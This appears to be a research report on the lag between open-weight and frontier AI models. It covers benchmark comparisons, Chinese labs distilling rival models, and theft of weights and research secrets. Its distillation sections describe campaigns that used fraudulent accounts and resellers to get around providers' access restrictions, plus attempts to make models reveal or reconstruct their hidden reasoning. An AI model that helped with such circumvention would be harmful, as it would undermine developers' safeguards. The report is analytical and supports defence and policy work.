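How far Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, lags the frontier depends on the skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it matched GPT-5.2 overall, a lag of six months, but matched the newer Opus 4.6 in hacking, a lag of four months. Cloutier and colleagues also found that it matched GPT-5.2, using four tests of programming, web research and office work. The six-month figure is more credible because two groups using different tests matched GLM-5.2 to the same closed model. On the Artificial Analysis index, however, it matched GPT-5.4 and was only 3.4 months behind.

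The gap also depends on the length of the task. On 70 short hacking problems from AISI, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier. AISI then tested models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because a particular step was too hard or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI also gives this result less weight because there are few such networks to test on.

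Researchers can also compare models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would need. Lyptus Research did this with 291 hacking tasks and found that open models trailed by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. The task length that the best models could handle had also been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long.

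Results like these depend on how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) the tester lets the model process. GPT-5.3 Codex could handle 3.1-hour tasks when Lyptus let it process two million tokens, and 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that improvement equals ten months of progress, which is more than most estimates of the lag itself. A comparison is misleading if one model gets a much larger token allowance than the other.

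Equal token allowances are not entirely fair either, because tokens from open-weight models are often cheaper. At advertised prices, a full attempt on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. Repeated attempts would make up for some of the lag on problems the weaker model occasionally solves, but not on those it never solves.

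### Percentage points and months

Headlines often compare scores, but a small difference in scores can hide a long delay. GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 6 percentage points on CAISI's science questions and by 33 on the abstract puzzles. The science gap is smaller mostly because scores near 100 percent have little room to rise. GPT-5.5's odds of answering correctly were 2.7 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's on the science questions and 4.4 times on the puzzles.

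A large difference in scores can also close quickly. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* describes a test in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open-weight models trailed by about seven months. If the score rose steadily, a seven-month lag would mean a gap of about 36 percentage points.

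The ECI has no ceiling at 100 percent, but its points don't convert into months at a fixed rate. The eight-point gap between open-weight and closed models equals a little over eight months of progress at the frontier's pace from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, but about five and a half months at its faster pace from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. If the leaders speed up, the gap in points can therefore grow while the lag in months stays the same.

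### Whether the gap is closing

The table lists the main published estimates. For individual models, the lag runs to the model's release.

| Published | Source | Comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models on the ECI, averaged since January 2023 | 3 |
| 2026 | The Decoder | Lyptus Research's 291 hacking tasks | 5.7 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on tests in five fields | 8 |
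| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models on the ECI, averaged since January 2026 | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 on tests in several fields | 6 |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking | 4 to 7 |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 on tests of agents | 4.8 and 6 |
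| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Photographs of furniture assembly | 7 |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on a hacking version of the ECI | 6 to 7 |

Several of these sources also report trends, but the trends conflict. Epoch AI's average lag grew from three months to four, though the earlier figure covers almost three years and the later one only five months. On the 17 benchmarks, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and then grew. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank from between six and ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven.

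Cloutier and colleagues make the boldest claim, that open models catch up in half the time in each new era of AI. In the era of reasoning models, they count 8.5 months from OpenAI's o1-preview to the first open model that matched it. In the present era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 after six. Half of 8.5 months is about 4.3, which is close to the Kimi figure but well below the GLM one. With only three eras to compare, whether the pattern holds can depend on the choice of one starting model.

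The choice of tests can also change the measured lag. On Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, R1 scored 12 points below o1-preview when it came out, so they counted the catch-up time until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025. In Epoch AI's table, the original R1 already scored higher than o1-preview, four months after o1-preview's release. On Epoch AI's figures, the catch-up time has not fallen since the reasoning era began.

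*How far behind is open-source AI?* also reports a steep fall in the lag, from nearly ten months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months in 2026. The ten-month figure is doubtful. The Artificial Analysis index puts V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, but on the ECI V3 scores six points higher than Opus and is only 3.5 months behind the first closed model to match it. The Artificial Analysis index uses tests hard enough for today's models, and older models all score low on them, so their order is partly luck.

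In the same article, Cloutier and colleagues more convincingly suggest that the gap moves in cycles. A leading company finds a better method and jumps ahead, then its rivals work out what it did, partly through distillation, and close the gap. The estimated lag will therefore be longer just after a jump than just before the next one. But a lag measures the age of the closed model a follower has just matched, so it takes months to reflect a new jump. GLM-5.2's four-month lag in hacking compares it with models from February 2026. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview came out about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's hacking index, and AISI warns that its own estimate does not predict how soon open models will repeat that advance.

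The argument resumed in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described GLM-5.3, which Z.ai considered so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* said the simplest explanation for how so small a model could match the leading public American ones was that Z.ai is very good at its work. Epoch AI later measured GLM-5.3 on a range of hacking tests and put it six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Both assessments can be accurate, because a model can be close to most of its American rivals and still well behind the best one.

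The evidence for Kimi K3 is even thinner. If it outscores Claude Fable 5, which came out in June, the lag on those tests is less than two months. CAISI's preliminary estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability is based on one benchmark with 41 tasks. A model that would solve half of them on average could easily score 15 percentage points higher or lower by luck.

The estimates show no clear trend. On broad tests, the best open-weight models seem to have stayed about four to eight months behind the frontier since the start of 2026, with longer lags on private tests and shorter ones on tests that developers know well. That is still close enough for a follower's model to be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

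### Between American companies, and between closed models

The same method gives much shorter lags for the leading American companies. In Epoch AI's table from May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 came eight weeks after the first model from any company to reach its score, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. By the same measure, Meta's Muse Spark was nine weeks behind and xAI's Grok 4.20 was twelve days behind.

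The leader also changed repeatedly. Google had the highest score in November 2025, and OpenAI passed it in December. On 5 February, OpenAI and Anthropic both released models that scored higher still. Google regained first place two weeks later, and OpenAI took it back two weeks after that. Most of these models scored within about a point of one another, much less than the uncertainty in their scores, so the exact order means little. Cloutier and colleagues count a new model from OpenAI or Anthropic every 51 days on average in the agent era, so a lag of eight weeks is about one release.

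A company can lead in one kind of work while trailing on the overall index. Claude Opus 4.5 was three and a half months behind GPT-5 on the ECI when Anthropic released it in November 2025. But Cloutier and colleagues say most experts date the start of the agent era to Opus 4.5, because it was so reliable at long tasks.

In Epoch AI's table, China's closed models are no closer to the frontier than its open ones. Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus was almost eight months behind GPT-5, while the open Kimi K2.6 was five months behind Gemini 3 Pro. Alibaba released the stronger Qwen 3.7 Max in May, but Epoch AI had not scored it.

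### Models that nobody outside can test

All these figures compare models that outsiders can use, or at least test. The laboratories may be further apart, because a leader can keep a finished model to itself for months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Any wait on the follower's side narrows the difference again:

lag between laboratories = lag between releases + leader's wait − follower's wait.

Cloutier and colleagues estimate how long the leader waited before releasing a more recent model. Companies seldom publish when they finish training, so the estimate assumes that Anthropic finished training Mythos, which it first restricted to selected users, in mid-February 2026. On that assumption, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, about 114 days later.

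Z.ai waited two weeks before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. If a follower waits that long, the leader waits 114 days, and the follower's release comes six months after the leader's, then the follower's laboratory is more than nine months behind. The true gap would be smaller if the follower also tested the model before announcing the delay, as it probably did.

Changes in the wait between training and release can also distort trends. If leaders now release models sooner after training than OpenAI did with GPT-4, the best released models are closer to the best models labs have than they were in 2023. Followers would then be catching up with the leading labs faster than release dates suggest. The wait for Claude Fable 5 was about three and a half months shorter than for GPT-4, but either wait may not be typical.

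The comparison leaves out some models. Epoch AI warns that closed developers do not always release their most capable models, whether for safety, for commercial reasons or to keep an advantage. Its table lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased, with no score. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, though they have less reason to hold them back while trying to win customers from the leaders.

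Which lag matters depends on the decision. Someone defending a hospital's computers needs the lag between releases, because it determines when attackers will be able to download a model with today's best hacking skills. A government that wants to know how long its developers could pause needs the lag between laboratories, which is probably longer, but nobody outside the laboratories can measure it.

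## Training on a rival's outputs

A follower can stay within months of the leader partly by training on the outputs of the leader's models. This is a form of distillation, in which a weaker model (the student) trains on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. Distilling a competitor's model can also spread its capabilities to followers, and in 2026 the practice became a subject of dispute between the American and Chinese governments.

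### From prompts to a trained model

The developer first chooses prompts. To teach a model programming, the developer needs thousands of varied programming tasks, including some the model cannot already do. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part.

The developer then sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers. If possible, it also saves the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. The reasoning for a mathematics problem shows the student a method it can use on other problems, while the answer gives it one fact.

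Some answers will be wrong or badly written, so the developer filters them out. A program can run the code in an answer or compare a result with a known solution, and another model can score essays or advice. The developer then trains the student on the answers that pass.

Chinese researchers have described these steps openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In a November 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. Researchers at Xidian University, working with a police counterterrorism laboratory, had an OpenAI model answer each question eight times and corrected the weaker answers by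 hand, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*.

A teacher can also help with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts from DeepSeek that made Claude grade answers against a list of criteria. Developers can also use a teacher to write tens of thousands of practice tasks.

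### Learning from answers and from probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more, and then picks one. An outsider usually sees only the token it picked. Training on such sampled answers minimises

loss = −Σₜ log *q*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *x* is the prompt, *y*ₜ is token number *t* of the teacher's answer, and *q* is the probability the student gives that token after reading everything before it. The loss is high when the student finds the teacher's words unlikely, and training adjusts the student's weights to make them likelier. Pre-training uses the same formula, with text from the web in place of the teacher's answers.

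A developer that can see the teacher's full probabilities, *p*, can minimise

loss = −Σₜ Σᵥ *p*(*v* | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁) log *q*(*v* | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *v* runs through the whole vocabulary. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave distillation its name in 2015 with a method of this kind.

Suppose the teacher gives three possible next words probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 percent, while the student gives them 20, 30 and 50. The full probabilities show that the student's estimate is much too low for the first word and much too high for the third. A sampled answer contains only one of the three words. With enough samples of the same choice, the loss on sampled words averages out to the loss on the full probabilities. But a long answer soon differs from every other answer in the data, so the student rarely gets a second sample of the same choice and needs more data to learn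 the same thing.

In this example, the second loss starts at 1.40 and reaches its minimum of 0.90 when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Neither formula rewards the student for improving on the teacher.

Companies that sell access to closed models return the text and, at most, the probabilities of a few of the most likely tokens. Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that this rules out the second method for their customers. Anyone running an open-weight model can still use the method, because they can read all the model's probabilities. In some newer recipes, the student writes an answer and the teacher rates every token. These recipes need the same access, so a follower can generally use them only with teachers it can run itself.

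### What experiments have transferred

An early experiment suggested that student models picked up a teacher model's authoritative tone more than its ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues trained open models with up to 13 billion weights on as much as 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on one set of factual questions, the largest student's score fell from 20 percent before the training to 15 percent after it, while ChatGPT scored 31 percent.

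A narrower version of the experiment worked much better. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the same model on about 6,000 questions and answers that resembled the test, its score rose to 27 percent, closing more than half the gap to ChatGPT. They concluded that imitation could teach a specific skill, but that broad improvement required starting with a better model.

The gains were far larger once teacher models' outputs included their reasoning and students had stronger pre-training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek used its own reasoning model, R1, to produce most of a set of about 800,000 examples, then trained smaller open models on the set. A student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent on a 2024 American mathematics competition, close to the 79.8 percent scored by R1, which is about 20 times as large. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with extensive reinforcement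 learning but no teacher scored only 47 percent.

A small number of examples can be enough. Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 problems, each with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised the model's score on the same competition from 27 to 50 percent. Training on 1,000 examples chosen at random instead gave 37 percent, and training on all 59,000 in their collection gave 53. The competition has only 30 questions, so 50 and 53 percent differ by one answer, but the jump from 27 percent is too large to be luck alone.

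The strongest model is not always the best teacher. Guha, Marten, Keh and colleagues (2025) found in *OpenThoughts* that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests. Using 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B, they trained a model with seven billion weights that scored 53 percent on the 2025 competition, 15 points above DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. Lambert observes that teams building open models have had trouble updating their training recipes to use the strongest teachers. A follower may therefore gain less than it expects from access to the newest closed model.

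The later results are more consistent with the earlier one than they first appear. The Qwen models had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics, and a few thousand worked solutions taught them to apply it at length. Mathematics competitions also suit distillation unusually well, because a computer can check the answers and good working is easy to imitate. Distilled models tend to do worse on less common tasks, according to *GLM 5.2 is the new best open model*. This could explain the longer lags on private tests, but so could tuning to public tests.

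Most leading developers now use distillation early in post-training, to teach a model the basics of a skill. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, attributes the large gains to the reinforcement learning that follows. In that phase the model must learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power, and a rival's model cannot generate them in its place. Lambert thinks distillation has been losing importance for this reason.

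### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning to build R1. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate that Google had also reported attempts to distil its models.

Anthropic published the most detailed figures that month. It had traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Anthropic identified the companies from technical records of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

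Interconnects puts the MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges at 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, used about 20 billion tokens in the comparable phase of training. The MiniMax and Moonshot exchanges would have cost roughly $2 million to $6 million at $15 per million tokens, Claude Sonnet's list price for output at the time.

Lambert considers DeepSeek's share too small to have had much effect on its next large model. The small size alone doesn't establish this, because the *s1* experiment transformed a model with only 1,000 examples. But that model had not previously been trained for long reasoning, whereas DeepSeek had built R1 a year earlier.

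In April, the White House accused groups based in China of industrial-scale distillation in a memo, as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the same accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

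Some of the agencies' details are hard to reconcile with release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 did not come out until that August. DeepSeek updated both models later, but GPT-5 could not have contributed to the original R1 or to anything else DeepSeek trained before August.

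The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, because the two models came out so close together. A photograph in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) shows Moonshot presenting Kimi K3 at a Shanghai conference on 18 July, less than six weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5. Both accounts could be partly right, since Moonshot may have collected the data in time to use it only in the last stages of training.

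China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and that distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. At least one American developer has trained on a Chinese model's outputs. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its model Inkling.

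Distillation is a standard technique and is not itself illegal, but the complaint is about fake accounts and broken terms of service. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 for others to use, while Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. AsiaOne reports that at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that Anthropic is the right company to complain, because it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it pirated half a million books.

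### How well the defences work

Developers try to recognise distillers by their accounts and by the pattern of their requests. Tens of thousands of variations on one request, all aimed at the same skill, look suspicious even if each looks harmless alone. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, so the method can work. But distillers spread their requests across many accounts. The exchanges Anthropic counted average fewer than 700 per account, which a busy programmer could easily match.

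Blocking accounts slows distillers but doesn't stop them. They buy access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of other customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it. Anthropic announced stronger checks in February. But if the American agencies are right, Moonshot was taking data from Fable 5 a few months later, and by mid-2026 Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, released that April. No developer has published the share of attempts it blocks.

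Labs can hide a model's reasoning, which is the most valuable part of the data for distillers. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from the start, and Google stopped showing Gemini's in full after researchers had begun to train on it. Lambert says the data would be very hard to train on without the reasoning. But distillers can try to make a model reveal or reconstruct it, and Anthropic caught both DeepSeek and Moonshot trying. In August 2026 Interconnects cited a recent paper that recovered reasoning from frontier models by simple methods, and called it puzzling that American companies had not fixed the weakness sooner.

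The American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. Savani and colleagues tested a related idea in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), changing how a model picks its words so that other models trained on its reasoning learn less. This also made the original model somewhat less accurate. A company that wrongly suspects an honest customer of distilling would also be selling that customer worse answers.

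A developer could withdraw its API and offer the model only inside its own products. Lambert doesn't expect any leading company to do this soon, because other businesses pay to build on these APIs. Even if one did, a distiller could still collect answers through the products, though more slowly.

### How many months it saves

No public estimate isolates how much time distillation saves a follower. The American agencies say it makes development timelines "significantly shorter" but give no number. Wildeford writes in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that it is unclear how much capability distillation transfers. According to Interconnects, its effect on the lag between American and Chinese models would probably be hard to measure.

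Anthropic's *2028* (2026) comes closest to estimating how much ending distillation would slow followers. It argues that the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, by Epoch AI's count, so this would add 5 to 17 months. But the estimate assumes that governments also stop China from getting American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, and Anthropic does not say how much each measure would contribute. The company also has a commercial interest in both.

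People disagree just as widely about how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this and called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Analysts quoted in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) credit Chinese developers with methods that let a model relate the parts of a long text to one another using less computing power. Z.ai says it got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 entirely by extending post-training. Interconnects argues that a developer cannot simply distil the practice environments and infrastructure this took.

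How much a company would lose without distillation probably depends on what other data it has. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written after visits to most of the leading Chinese developers, describes distillation as a quick fix for a shortage of good training data. Independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax need it most, while Alibaba and ByteDance can use data from their other businesses. China lacked a mature data supply industry, but the article argues that one would grow if developers needed it, so losing distillation would set them back only temporarily. By August, Interconnects was reporting that such an industry was growing quickly, with American suppliers selling to Chinese developers.

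To measure properly how much time distillation saves, a developer would have to train the same model twice, with and without a rival's outputs, and compare how long each took to reach the same level. DeepSeek's comparison of 72.6 and 47 percent comes closest. It shows that a teacher can help a small model a great deal, but it measures scores rather than months, and the student was far weaker than its teacher. The formal models of catch-up time therefore have no measured value to use for distillation's share of diffusion.

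### When the route opens and where it ends

Distillation can begin as soon as outsiders can query a model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. A follower still has to filter the answers, train on them and do its own reinforcement learning, so the new abilities reach its products weeks or months later. A leader that keeps a model to itself for four months delays this kind of copying by four months.

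Training on a rival's outputs helps less as the follower catches up. Suppose the rival's model can solve 90 of every 100 problems and the follower's model can solve 50 of those 90. Forty of the rival's solutions show the follower's model how to do something it could not do. Once the follower's model can solve 85, only five solutions are new to it, so the follower must collect eight times as many answers to get the same number of useful examples. It must also find harder prompts, which the rival's model is less likely to answer correctly.

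A student model cannot surpass its teacher by imitation alone, but filtering the teacher's outputs can help it do so. If a teacher solves a certain problem one time in four, eight independent attempts have a 90 percent chance of including a correct solution. A developer that keeps only correct solutions can train the student to solve such problems more often than the teacher does. The improvement comes from the program that checks the solutions, so filtering works best in fields where a program can do this, such as mathematics and programming. A student can also combine the strengths of several teachers.

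Whole models have outperformed their teachers in this way. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet outperformed its larger Claude Opus for a period, which Lambert attributes partly to good distillation from versions of Opus. According to the White House memo, distilled models do not match the full performance of the original, but Lebovic (2026) argues in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. In such cases the follower has added its own research and computing power.

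Leaders also use distillation, often with unreleased internal models as teachers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that shortcuts matter to the competition only if they help developers with few chips more than those with many. Distillation from a rival meets this condition because the follower gets a better teacher than it could yet build, while the leader has only its own models to learn from.

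Followers learn from several companies' models at once, which limits how much one company can slow them by holding back. The American agencies list models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among those that Moonshot used. If one company withheld its next model while the others released theirs, Moonshot could use the others, which would be almost as capable. If all of them held back, distillers could still use the models already on sale, but they would gain less from each round of training.

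## Theft of model weights and research secrets

A follower that distils a model has to wait until it can query the model, and then gets only an approximation. A thief who copies the weights gets the model itself, possibly before its release, which cuts the lag on that model to almost nothing. Stolen research methods take longer to help. They can make every later model cheaper or better, but only if the thief has the staff and computing power to use them.

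### What a thief gains

The cost of training makes weights worth stealing. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4. Running it cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. Someone who stole the weights could pay only the running cost, and could also remove the model's safeguards.

A stolen model soon becomes dated, however. If a follower is six months behind and steals the leader's best model, its own research should produce something as good about six months later. The leading Chinese developers are months behind, so a stolen model would save them months, unless it also sped up their research. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that the theft of weights could erase years of technological advantage. That might be true for a country that can't train large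 models at all.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier study to research methods. It cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a follower that stole six months' worth of methods could train an equally good model with about 40 percent less computing power, and could use the same methods in its next model.

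One of their examples is a technique that trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. A company that had stolen this technique before its publication could have made every language model it trained afterwards more useful, though it would not have gained a finished model. A thief without enough chips, data or engineers would gain little directly, but could sell the secret to someone who had them.

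Methods are also harder to protect than weights. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, and a company can keep them on a limited number of guarded machines. A method may fit into a few sentences, and many engineers may need to know it. Experts at a workshop held for the study pointed out that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, could have leaked in a conversation at a party.

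### How secure the leading developers are

RAND's 2024 study defines five security levels by the attackers that a developer could probably keep out.

| Security level | Attackers a developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

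Developers do not publish the security level they have reached, so outsiders must infer it from their policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's security standard for its more capable models. The standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It does not cover a state that targets Anthropic with new techniques, so it corresponds roughly to level 3. Anthropic expects to need protection against state-level theft later, especially if AI progress accelerates dramatically.

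The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that some other developers promise similar protection and others have made no public promise. In the summer of 2026, AI Futures Project judged American companies to be far from secure against states. The requirements for level 5 are still being developed, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first version.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted one or possibly two permanent leaks of models that were among the best of their day, involving Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The two findings are compatible because both companies had already shared the weights with selected outsiders, so nobody had to break in. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, since skilled spies leave few traces and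 victims may keep quiet.

### The Linwei Ding case

A Google employee, Linwei Ding, carried out the best-documented theft of AI secrets. Google hired him in 2019 to develop software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. Within a month of the first upload, a Chinese start-up had offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in China, Zhisuan, and was running it while still employed by Google. Zhisuan wrote in a document about Google's computing platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

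Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The trade secrets concerned Google's own AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They covered how to train and run large models but did not include any model's weights.

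Google limited access to these files and monitored its network, but Ding's job entitled him to see them. When Google noticed a new batch of uploads in December 2023, he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing. It then searched his past activity and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

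In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August. He found too little evidence that Ding had intended his conduct to benefit the Chinese government or known that it would, according to The Standard's *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. The theft convictions stood, although the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

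A court sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, while he was appealing, the State Department sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

A feeble and disorganised thief went unnoticed for 19 months at one of the world's richest technology companies, so a trained spy could presumably do better. The case is much weaker evidence of how much theft helps a follower. Zhisuan was a start-up looking for investors, and plans for a supercomputer are of little use without thousands of advanced chips. The Soviet Union faced a similar problem when it had plans for an atomic bomb but no plutonium.

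### What East Germany gained from industrial espionage

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, measured the benefit of theft across a whole economy. They used the records of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, to trace the information that its informants in the West supplied between 1970 and 1989. They then compared the flow of information relevant to each industrial sector with changes in the productivity gap between East and West Germany in that sector. Their measure of productivity was total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

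The productivity gap between East and West Germany narrowed more in sectors that received more stolen information. A one-standard-deviation increase in the flow of this information, a typical difference between a well-supplied sector and an average one, narrowed the gap by 7.3 percentage points, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022). Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, an East German industry that was half as productive as its Western counterpart would have been only about 43 percent as productive. The estimate could be too high if the government also invested more in the industries its spies favoured.

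Two decades of systematic theft helped East Germany noticeably, but it remained well behind West Germany. Most of the gain came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, and sectors already close to the West German level benefited most. Chinese AI developers are close to the frontier, so they are probably well placed to use what they steal. A leader might prevent much of the benefit by protecting its few best ideas, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such ideas are often simple enough to pass on in conversation.

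Glitz and Meyersson also found signs that stolen knowledge displaced some of East Germany's own research. A follower that cuts back its own research because it can steal would slow down more sharply if the thefts ended. In Gan's model of catch-up time, its unaided monthly progress, *a*, would be smaller, so it would take longer to catch a leader that had stopped.

The comparison with AI is loose. East Germany had a planned economy, and Western export restrictions stopped it from buying much of the technology it wanted. Theft may have helped East Germany more than it would help a Chinese AI company, which can read published research, hire from abroad and download open-weight models.

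### Whether slowing down could leave a larger lead

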